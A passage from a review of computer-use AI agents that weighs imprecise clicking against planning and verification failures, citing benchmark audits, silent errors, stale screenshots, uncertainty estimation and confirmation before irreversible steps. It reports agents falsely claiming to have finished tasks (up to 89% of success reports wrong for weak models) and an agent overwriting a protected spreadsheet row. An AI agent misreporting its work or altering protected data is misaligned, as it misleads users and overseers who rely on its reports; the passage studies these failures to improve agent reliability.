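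The scores mostly support the view that imprecision is not the main obstacle. XLANG Lab marked 45 of the tasks as requiring visual-spatial precision, which covers exact placement, geometry, timing and alignment. Claude Opus 4.7 fully completed 6 of these (13%) and GPT-5.5 completed 5 (11%), while each completed about 14% of the other tasks. If imprecision were the main obstacle, the gap should be much larger.

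The partial scores differ more between the two models. GPT-5.5 earned 51% of the credit on the precision tasks and about 48% on the rest, while Opus 4.7 earned 44% and about 53%. Their working methods could explain this, because an agent that writes an object's coordinates into a file can't misplace it with the mouse. GPT-5.5 relied mainly on code or direct file edits in 77 of the 108 tasks, and Opus 4.7 did so in only 15. But GPT-5.5 may also be better at judging images.

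Agents still often had trouble with the interface. An AI annotator, whose labels people checked, marked every run in which the agent misread, missed or couldn't reliably use something on the screen. This happened in 20% of GPT-5.5's runs, 46% of Opus 4.7's, 53% of Claude Sonnet 4.6's and 61% of MiniMax M3's. The annotator also labelled successful runs and could give one run several labels, so these percentages aren't shares of failures. At least 40 of the 50 Opus 4.7 runs with interface trouble also contained long series of failed retries. The labels don't show whether the trouble caused the retries, or whether the task would have succeeded without either.

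In some runs, execution was clearly the problem. On a hotel booking page, a pop-up kept moving, and the agent aimed at the close button's position in the screenshot, but the button had moved by the time it clicked. In a puzzle game, GPT-5.5 kept trying to drag pieces into place and never finished the level. XLANG Lab also found that 44% of the tasks that take people under half an hour were still hard for agents, and attributes this to demands such as moving targets and checking how a result looks.

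### An audit of 150 failed runs

*How Benchmarks Mis-Score Computer-Use Agents* (Dong, Ma and colleagues, 2026) looked for the cause of each failure in 150 public runs that five benchmarks had scored as failures. Of these runs, 57 came from OSWorld and 93 from tests of web tasks. GPT-5.5 and a Claude Sonnet model examined every run, and two groups of people independently reviewed 104 of them, including every run on which the models disagreed.

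The reviewers first checked whether the agent had really failed, and in 15.3% of cases it hadn't. In 10.7% the agent had done the task but the checking program rejected its solution, and in 4.7% the task itself was broken. For example, one OSWorld task called for the battery level of a virtual machine that had no battery. Another 3.3% of cases remained unclear.

For the 122 genuine failures, the reviewers then looked for the earliest mistake that made the run fail and assigned it to one of three tiers:

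| Tier | Type of mistake (number of runs) | Total | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planning and specification | Violating the instruction (18), repeating a plan without finding an alternative (20), relying on a feature that doesn't exist (5) | 43 | 35.2% |
| Execution and grounding | Wrong coordinates or control (9), invalid tool arguments or tool limits (6), losing earlier information (2) | 17 | 13.9% |
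| Verification and feedback | Repeating an action that has no effect (36), stopping too early (8), missing or wrong check (4) | 48 | 39.3% |
| None of the three | | 6 | 4.9% |
| Tier unclear | | 8 | 6.6% |

Wrong coordinates or controls account for only 7% of genuine failures, and that figure includes well-aimed clicks on the wrong control. Because there were so few runs, the true share could be between about 4% and 13%.

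The largest category may contain more misses. It covers agents that had a workable plan but didn't notice that an action had no effect. One agent clicked "ALL RESULTS" 27 times while the page kept showing "No Results". That agent apparently hit its target, but it was the wrong thing to click. An agent that repeatedly clicked just beside a button would also see no change, and a reviewer could reasonably blame its failure to notice rather than the first miss. If all 36 runs in this category began with a miss, the share of failures that started with a wrong place or control would rise from 7% to 37%. The real share is probably much closer to 7%, since many actions have no effect for other reasons.

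The reasons given for the failures are also less certain than the judgments that runs failed. The two AI reviewers' agreement, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, was 0.71 on whether a run had really failed but only 0.41 on why.

The results may not carry over to the models of late 2026, since the web runs come from a collection published in 2025. Web agents also often choose elements from a list of the page's contents, in which case they can't miss by a few pixels. On OSWorld, 10 of the 57 recorded failures (17.5%) were wrong verdicts. That share probably grows as agents improve, because genuine failures become rarer while broken tasks keep producing wrong verdicts.

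### Right reasoning, wrong action

Another way to identify a slip is to compare an agent's action with the reasoning it wrote just before acting. *Say One Thing, Do Another?* (Dong, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) makes this comparison for six open models with 7 to 32 billion parameters, using recorded Android tasks from three datasets.

Let a be the agent's action, a* the reference action, c the written reasoning and f(c) the action that this reasoning implies. The action is correct if a = a*, and the reasoning is correct if f(c) = a*. This gives four quadrants:

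| | Action correct | Action wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Reasoning correct | Ideal | Execution gap |
| Reasoning wrong | Reasoning gap | Both wrong |

Another model, AgentCPM-GUI-8B, determines f(c) by reading the reasoning, the screenshot and any record of earlier steps, and producing the action that should follow.

This "execution gap" isn't the difference between choosing the right operation and getting the whole step right. Suppose the correct action is to tap "Save":

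| Reasoning | Action | Operation | Quadrant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tap "Save" | Taps far from the button | Correct | Execution gap |
| Tap "Cancel" | Taps "Cancel" | Correct | Both wrong |
| Tap "Save" | Scrolls down | Wrong | Execution gap |

The first two rows look the same when only operations and parameters are compared, so telling them apart requires the written reasoning. The third row counts as an execution gap even though the agent chose the wrong operation.

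The next table shows results for six of the 18 combinations of model and dataset, as percentages of all steps. The last column, calculated from the others, shows the share of wrong actions that followed correct reasoning.

| Model and dataset | Action correct | Reasoning right, action wrong | Both wrong | Reasoning wrong, action right | Share of wrong actions with right reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
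| AgentCPM-GUI-8B, AITZ | 76.3 | 3.5 | 20.2 | 9.4 | 15 |
| AgentCPM-GUI-8B, CAGUI | 91.2 | 2.3 | 6.5 | 8.1 | 26 |
| UI-TARS-1.5-7B, AndroidControl | 76.1 | 5.5 | 18.4 | 5.4 | 23 |
| UI-TARS-1.5-7B, CAGUI | 68.4 | 15.3 | 16.3 | 2.1 | 49 |
| GUI-Owl-32B, AndroidControl | 69.9 | 10.4 | 19.7 | 6.2 | 35 |
| GUI-Owl-7B, CAGUI | 61.0 | 21.8 | 17.3 | 2.9 | 56 |

Across all 18 combinations, between 15% and 56% of wrong actions followed correct reasoning. The shares were highest on CAGUI, a set of Chinese apps. Dong, Zhou and colleagues suggest that models without training on such apps could reason about the unfamiliar screens but struggled to act on them.

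In 14 of the 18 combinations, the agent's reasoning was correct more often than its action. But in most combinations, the reasoning was already wrong in more than half of the failed steps, so Dong, Zhou and colleagues go too far when they conclude that the main bottleneck is turning reasoning into action.

The evaluator is another reason for caution. It agreed with human judgements in 77% to 94% of cases, so its error rate is about as large as the gaps it measures. It is also one of the six tested models and gets 91% of the actions on CAGUI right by itself, so it may sometimes infer the right action from another model's vague reasoning. That would make the other model's execution gap look larger.

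Some mismatches are technicalities. In one example, the agent wrote that it would tap the back arrow in the corner of a news app, then pressed the phone's own back button. The reference action was also to press the phone's button, so the agent's action counted as right and its reasoning as wrong.

Both kinds of mismatch became rarer as the size of UI-TARS increased from 2 to 7 to 72 billion parameters. The paper reports that a gap of more than 10% remained even in the largest version, but this conflicts with its own figure of about 9% for the 7-billion-parameter versions.

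### Keyboard, code and command line

If poor aim caused most failures, agents should do much better without a mouse. Many agents already do much of their work without one. In OSWorld 2.0, clicks made up 27% of actions, terminal commands 25% and keyboard shortcuts 14%.

Newer models may use the command line more. *RecreationWorld* (2026) describes one pair of runs in which Claude models had to rebuild an existing text editor. Opus 4.8 used the command line 83 times and the desktop controls 111 times, while Opus 5 used the command line 221 times and the desktop controls 19 times. But 88 of Opus 5's commands sent mouse or keyboard input, moved windows or took screenshots, so it was still partly operating the screen, through the command line.

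*CUA-Universe* (2026) reports that its own agent solved a net 41 more of 244 OSWorld tasks when it could use a command line as well as the screen. The gain can't all come from avoiding imprecise clicks, because commands also replace long sequences of steps.

Zhou, Zhang and colleagues tested agents on 440 desktop tasks. The agents either operated the screen or used a prepared set of commands for each program, without combining the two, and they couldn't edit files directly. GPT-5.4 completed 59.1% of the tasks on screen and 24.3% with commands. The best command-line agent, which used the newer GPT-5.5, completed 48.2%.

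When the researchers added functions the commands had lacked, the command-line score rose to 69.3%, ten points above the best score on screen. But they used information from the checking programs to decide what to add, so they treat the result as an upper limit.

In 61% of the 80 failed on-screen runs examined for GPT-5.4, the agent followed a wrong or incomplete procedure, for example by skipping a confirmation. In the other 39%, it didn't find or reach the right control. This second group probably includes near misses, but also cases in which the agent never discovered the right menu, so imprecise clicks must explain well under 39% of these failures.

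Other comparisons depend heavily on the choice of tasks. In *OpenComputer* (2026), Claude Sonnet 4.6 completed 73.0% of 343 tasks on screen and 67.2% with a command line, but took 622 seconds per task on screen and 141 with commands. *Beyond the GUI Paradigm* (2026) reports that every command-line agent beat every screen agent on 45 phone tasks chosen to suit the command line. The largest lead, about 52 percentage points, came in tasks such as totalling or ranking many items. Commands help there mainly because they handle many items at once, which would benefit even an agent with perfect aim.

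Agents also make different mistakes when they use code. In an OSWorld 2.0 task, GPT-5.5 edited a spreadsheet's underlying file and overwrote a protected row instead of adding new rows below it.

### Is computer use solved?

The best agents now complete most short tasks. Yutori's *OSWorld-Verified Leaderboard* (2026), which copies the official results, shows that by August Claude Fable 5 had completed 86.0% of tasks and the best system, which may combine several models and tools, had completed 90.2%. *cua-speedrun* (2026) notes that several developers report scores above the human level on this benchmark.

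In September, OpenAI said in *GPT-6 Astra* that its new model handles "the most demanding professional work" with unmatched speed, accuracy and judgement. XLANG Lab had written in June that agents were still far from professional-level computer use. Both had an interest in what they concluded, since OpenAI sells the model and XLANG Lab was presenting a benchmark that it wanted others to find difficult.

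XLANG Lab's launch figures are already out of date. The table gives newer OSWorld 2.0 scores from a public leaderboard compiled by Steel, a software company. A dash means the leaderboard gives no strict score.

| Model | Partial score (%) | Strict score (%) | Who ran the test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 77.9 | 41.7 | Anthropic, with modified tasks and grading |
| GPT-6 Astra | 72.6 | – | OpenAI, on the offline tasks only |
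| Claude Opus 5 | 70.6 | – | Anthropic |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 69.2 | – | Google, on the offline tasks only, best of three runs |
| Claude Opus 5 | 68.3 | 31.4 | Snorkel AI, a co-author of the benchmark |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 54.8 | 20.6 | XLANG Lab, at launch |

Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra are predecessors of Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra. The tests differ in tasks and grading, so differences of a few points between models mean little, but the improvement since June is large. Speed has also improved, with OpenAI reporting about 40 minutes per task for GPT-6 Astra, compared with about 75 for GPT-5.6 Sol.

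Steel ranks models by the partial score, while Epoch AI, a research organisation, charts the strict one, so the same Fable 5.1 run can appear as 78% or 42%. The strict score is more relevant to a user who wants to submit an expense claim without checking it, while the partial score may matter more to someone who reviews and finishes the agent's work.

### How the mix of tasks changes the answer

The same agent can seem to have an execution problem on one benchmark and a planning problem on another. Let q be the chance that it fails for a reason other than imprecision, m the share of tasks that need a precise action, and e the chance that it gets such an action wrong and doesn't correct it. If these are independent, and imprecision counts as the cause only when nothing else went wrong, the share of failures due to imprecision is

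(1 − q) · m · e / [q + (1 − q) · m · e].

Suppose an agent gets 70% of its precise actions right. The values for q in this table are invented. The 14% for short tasks is close to the share of OSWorld tasks that need a drag, and the 42% for long tasks is the share that XLANG Lab marked as needing precision.

| Type of benchmark | q | m | e | Failed tasks | Share due to imprecision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
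| Short desktop tasks | 15% | 14% | 30% | 19% | 19% |
| Long workflows | 70% | 42% | 30% | 74% | 5% |
| Drawing, with two exact points per task | 15% | 100% | 51% | 58% | 74% |

The agent's aim is equally good in all three rows, yet imprecision explains 5% of its failures on long workflows and 74% on drawings.

The results also depend on how slips are counted. Dong, Zhou and colleagues scored individual steps, so every slip lowered the score. In the audit of failed runs, a slip counted only if it made the whole task fail. Agents get many chances to correct a slip in ordinary software, but fewer on a drawing canvas.

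If agents became better at planning but not at aiming, imprecision would account for a larger share of failures. If q in the long workflows fell from 70% to 30%, the agent would fail 39% of the tasks instead of 74%, but imprecision would account for 23% of those failures instead of 5%, because more runs would reach the point where a precise action decides the result.

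## Wrong actions that produce no error message

An agent has to notice a slip to correct it. A mistyped command in a terminal usually produces an error message, because few strings of letters are valid commands. A misplaced click usually doesn't, because almost every part of the screen belongs to some program, which responds as if the click were intended. The agent then plans its next steps assuming the click worked.

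### From a missed date to a wrong booking

Suppose a user wants a hotel room for the night of 10 March. The website's calendar shows each day as a 40-by-40-pixel square, and the agent clicks 24 pixels below the centre of the 10th. The click lands 4 pixels inside the square underneath, which is the 17th. This is a valid date, so the website lists the rooms available that night. The agent picks a room, enters the guest's details and presses "Book". If the booking takes ten actions, operation accuracy is 100% and step success is 90%, but the room is for the wrong night.

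The consequences depend less on the size of the error than on what lies next to the target. The same miss at the edge of the calendar might hit empty space and do nothing. Here it selects the wrong date, and every later step depends on that date. The agent could still notice the date above the list of rooms or on the payment page, but only if it compares what it sees with the user's request. The audit of 150 failed runs suggests that agents often don't check what their actions have done.

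Some misses are easier to notice. *VISUALSKILL* (Jiang, An et al., 2026) describes a run in which the agent read an instruction to click "Save" at the bottom of a dialog, but clicked the title bar instead and closed the application. The next screenshot would at least show that the application had closed.

### The screen changes before the click

A coordinate can be correct when the agent takes the screenshot and wrong by the time it clicks. *Temporal UI State Inconsistency in Desktop GUI Agents* (Xu, 2026) measured the delay between screenshot and click for Claude Opus 4.6 on ten OSWorld tasks, and found that it averaged 6.51 seconds and ranged from 3.18 to 13.23. If a web page shows a new advertisement every 5 seconds, the one in the screenshot will be gone after an average delay. The average is only a rough figure because it comes from ten tasks with one model, and faster models will shorten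 the delay.

In *Atomicity for Agents*, Jiang, Liu and colleagues (2026) give an example from the Forbes homepage, where a late-loading advertisement can cover the place the agent has chosen to click. They tested ten open-source agents on nine purpose-built web pages and five real websites whose content changed while the agents were planning. Seven agents clicked on coordinates, and the other three selected page elements by their identifiers.

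| What changed | Example | Agents using coordinates | Agents using identifiers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Layout | A pop-up covers the link to an article | Failed every case | Passed every case |
| Data | A ticket's price rises from $500 to $700 | Failed every case | Failed every case |
| Validity | A one-time password expires | Failed every case | Failed every case |

An identifier still refers to the right button after the button moves, and if the button disappears, the action typically fails instead of clicking something else. But identifiers don't help when the price changes. The instruction was to buy the ticket for $600 or less, so if the price rose above $600 after the agent read it as $500, the agent could press the right button and still break the rule.

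These results don't show how often such failures happen in ordinary use, because the researchers timed the changes on their own pages and chose websites known to change. *One Step, Four Clocks* adds that unless an agent keeps watching the screen while it decides, it can completely miss an event, such as a notification that appears and vanishes between two screenshots.

### The field shows a value that the program hasn't accepted

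Typing a value avoids having to hit an exact point on a slider, but it can also fail silently. Jiang, An and colleagues found form fields that appeared to accept a typed value, then rejected it when the agent confirmed the entry. One was a margin setting in LibreOffice that doesn't accept units. If an agent types "2 cm" and takes a screenshot before confirming, the screenshot shows "2 cm" and the entry looks correct.

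In another run, the agent typed "Heading 2" into the style box of LibreOffice Writer. The box showed the new name, but the paragraph's style changed only when the agent pressed Return. To be sure a value has taken effect, an agent has to confirm it and then check the result, for example by reopening the dialog.

Jiang, An and colleagues tried to make such checks easier by giving Claude Opus 4.6 a guide to each program, with pictures of what the screen should look like. Across 177 tasks in eight groups, the average score was 0.303 without a guide, 0.373 with a text-only guide and 0.456 with pictures. After reading the runs, they concluded that the pictures helped the agent find the right controls and check its progress, but the scores don't show how much each contributed. Pictures also take up space in the model's input. In a separate test, a weaker model, Qwen3.5-397B, did no better with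 the illustrated guide than without any guide.

### The final screen looks right

An agent can also skip a necessary step or get it wrong and still reach a plausible final screen. *ProBench* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, AAAI 2026), a set of phone tasks, gives the hypothetical example of ordering the cheapest wireless mouse. The agent should sort the search results by price before choosing. If it taps beside the sorting option, or never tries to sort, it can still buy a wireless mouse. The purchase screen shows a wireless mouse whether or not the agent sorted the results, so an evaluator that sees only this screen would count the order as correct in both cases.

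ProBench has 149 tasks that can be judged from the last screen alone and 68 that also depend on earlier steps. For the second group, software describes each click in words, and a model judges the list of actions together with the last screenshot. Gemini 2.5 Pro, the best agent tested, completed 45.6% of the last-screen tasks and 27.9% of the other 68.

That difference doesn't measure false success, because an agent can also fail by never finishing. The published rates do, however, allow an estimate of how often agents wrongly reported that they had finished:

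| Agent | Tasks completed | Wrongly reported as complete | Share of reports that were wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 87 | 13 | 13% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-72B | 80 | 39 | 33% |
| InternVL3-8B | 11 | 84 | 88% |
| GUI-R1-3B | 18 | 148 | 89% |

All these models date from 2025. Some of Gemini's 13 false reports may be the judge's mistakes. Its verdicts matched people's on 96.0% of the last-screen tasks and 89.7% of the others, so about 13 of the 217 verdicts for each agent would be wrong. Judging errors can't explain the figures for the two weakest agents, whose reports of success were almost worthless.

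### Pop-ups, slow pages and lost connections

Interruptions give an agent more opportunities to misjudge the screen. In *GUI-Robust*, Yang, Song and colleagues (2025) collected 200 tasks in which an action had no effect, a page loaded slowly, the connection failed, or an advertisement, cookie notice, login page or captcha got in the way. They tested five models from 2025 or earlier on 197 of these tasks and on 302 ordinary ones. Each table cell gives the percentage for ordinary tasks, then for interrupted ones.

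| Model | Correct action | Correct location | Task success |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 56.3 / 55.1 | 1.9 / 2.0 | 0.3 / 0 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-72B | 57.0 / 48.5 | 3.0 / 1.0 | 1.3 / 0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 50.6 / 45.2 | 6.8 / 5.1 | 0 / 0 |
| UI-TARS-1.5-7B | 35.4 / 28.9 | 62.3 / 61.8 | 21.6 / 4.7 |
| CogAgent-9B | 33.1 / 23.5 | 54.3 / 44.4 | 14.4 / 2.1 |

UI-TARS found the correct location almost as often as before, but chose the correct action less often and completed far fewer tasks. In one case, a login page appeared unexpectedly on 58.com. UI-TARS chose to click "58.com" instead of reporting the problem, and that click would have sent it into a loop. CogAgent's accuracy fell by about 10 percentage points on both actions and locations.

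UI-TARS and CogAgent also reverse the usual pattern by getting the location right more often than the action. One reason may be that GUI-Robust's action score is stricter than operation accuracy, since it also requires the action's content to match, such as the text to type or the label of the button.

General-purpose models chose the correct action more often than the two specialised agents in the interrupted tasks, and Yang, Song and colleagues conclude from this that the general-purpose models are more aware of anomalies. But these models also had higher action scores on ordinary tasks, and only GPT-4o's score fell much less than the specialised agents' scores when tasks were interrupted.

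The general models' location scores may reflect a technical problem. In a separate test of single steps, Qwen2.5-VL-7B located only 4.8% of targets, although it scores 88.8% on ScreenSpot-v2. It may have given coordinates on a different scale from the one used for scoring. If the larger Qwen model had the same problem, its low location scores are weak evidence of how interruptions affect aim.

*Benchmarking and Improving GUI Agents in High-Dynamic Environments* (2026) classifies GUI-Robust as an offline dataset because it consists of recorded screens. GUI-Robust can therefore test whether an agent responds correctly to a pop-up it can already see, but not what happens when one appears between the screenshot and the click. The ordinary and interrupted tasks also require different actions, since only the interrupted ones can call for waiting or asking a person for help.

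### Can a model tell when it is likely to miss?

An agent could avoid some silent errors if its confidence reliably indicated which clicks were likely to miss, but models tend to be overconfident. In *Enhancing Trustworthy GUI Grounding via Self-Critiqued Reinforcement Learning*, Zhang, Fu and colleagues (2025) grouped clicks on ScreenSpot-Pro by the model's confidence and compared each group's confidence with the share of its clicks that hit the target. For example, a model that is 90% confident but hits 30% of its targets has a gap of 60 percentage points. The average gap was 48 to 63 points for three open models and 25 points for a model they had trained to estimate its own confidence.

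Wang, Fan and Wang (2026), in *SafeGround*, measure uncertainty without asking the model how confident it is. They have the model locate the same target ten times, with some randomness, and measure how widely the answers scatter. Software groups neighbouring points into regions and gives each region i a share pᵢ. The largest part of the uncertainty score is

1 − Σ pᵢ².

This measure of scatter is 0.18 when two regions have shares of 0.9 and 0.1, and 0.5 when their shares are equal. Two other measures make up the remaining 40% of the score.

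The method then uses examples with known answers to set a cut-off for how much uncertainty to accept. It picks the highest cut-off that keeps the share of misses among accepted clicks below a chosen limit, with 95% confidence. If 25 of 100 accepted clicks in the examples missed, the true miss rate could plausibly be as high as 33%, so the cut-off would satisfy a limit of 34% but not 30%. The agent carries out clicks whose uncertainty is below the cut-off and passes the others to a stronger model.

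Wang, Fan and Wang tested a method for estimating click uncertainty on six open models, using ScreenSpot-Pro. Given a random hit and a random miss, the method rated the miss as more uncertain 63% to 82% of the time, depending on the model, compared with 50% for guessing. Passing doubtful clicks to a second model also improved accuracy. Holo1.5-7B hit 52.4% of targets alone and Gemini 3 Pro hit 53.3%, but together they hit 58.7%.

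These models could not meet strict limits, because some of their misses looked as certain as their hits. The strictest limit in the main results allows 34% of accepted clicks to miss, and GTA1-7B could not meet a limit of 42%. GPT-6 Astra misses only about 7% of the same benchmark's targets without any filtering, so a new test is needed to show whether the method can pick out those few misses.

Locating each target ten times also requires about ten times as much computation. And the method can't detect a mistake that the model makes every time. In Scratch, GPT-5 tended to fail the same drags repeatedly, and ten similar wrong answers would make the model look certain. If the screenshot is out of date, all ten answers will be based on the old screen.

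### Checking before and after a click

Software can catch many clicks based on an outdated screenshot by checking the screen again just before the agent acts. In Xu's version, it takes a new screenshot and compares an area of 160 by 160 pixels around the target with the same area in the old screenshot. It stops the click if this area looks different or if more than 0.2% of the remaining pixels have changed. The check adds less than a tenth of a second.

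On a screen of 1920 by 1080 pixels, 0.2% is about the area of a 64-by-64-pixel square, so a small video anywhere could stop the agent. Xu saw no false alarms in 30 ordinary trials on a quiet desktop, but the true rate could still be as high as about 10%. The check also can't detect changes that leave the picture the same, and it caught almost none when Xu altered what a web page did without altering how it looked.

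Jiang, Liu and colleagues instead monitor changes to a web page's elements and their sizes. OpenAI's sample agent failed in all 14 test cases without this check and in none with it. A warning in the prompt to watch for changes made no difference. The check added less than 0.05 seconds per step and left a gap of about 0.13 seconds before the click. The researchers acknowledge that harmless updates, such as a new advertisement, can also cancel an action and alert the user.

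Neither check would prevent the wrong hotel booking, because the calendar didn't change. After clicking, the agent has to read the highlighted date and notice that 17 is the wrong day. The highlight alone shows only that the click had an effect.

Checking the result usually requires another call to the model. Xu estimates that a second call takes about 5 seconds, which would add about four minutes to a task of 50 actions. Checks can also use up an agent's limited number of steps. Jiang, An and colleagues' agent took eight actions to apply a heading style, which needs only two, and two of the eight were checks. It ran out of its 80 steps before saving the document and scored zero, although clumsy use of the style box wasted more steps than checking did.

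A check can also raise false alarms. Yang, Wang and colleagues found that agents often clicked a search box repeatedly because the screen looked almost the same before and after the box became active. Suppose 2 in 100 clicks miss, and a check catches 90% of the misses but wrongly flags 5% of the good clicks. Over 100 clicks, it raises 1.8 correct alarms and 4.9 false ones on average. If the agent responds to a false alarm by repeating the action, it may press a plus button twice and order one item too many.

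Checking afterwards is also too late if the action was a payment.

### Asking the user before an irreversible step

An agent can ask for confirmation before it pays, deletes or sends something. This takes the user's time and attention, and users who get many unnecessary requests may start approving them without reading. Confirmation also works only if the request contains the right information. If the agent meant to select 10 March but selected the 17th, and it asks "Book the room for 10 March?", the user will approve and the website will book the wrong date. A screenshot of the website's own summary would show this error. But even an accurate summary wouldn't reveal that the agent hadn't sorted the mice by price, unless it also listed the agent's steps.

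Waiting for an answer gives the page more time to change. If the user takes two minutes, the delay after the screenshot is almost 20 times the average that Xu measured. The agent therefore has to check the price and the page again after the user approves.

An agent also has to recognize that a step is irreversible before it can ask for confirmation. If it aims at "Edit order" but hits "Pay now" beside it, it has no reason to ask. The application could prevent this by checking which button is under the coordinates and blocking any click on "Pay now" until the user approves. That requires access to the page's structure, which an agent working only from screenshots doesn't have.
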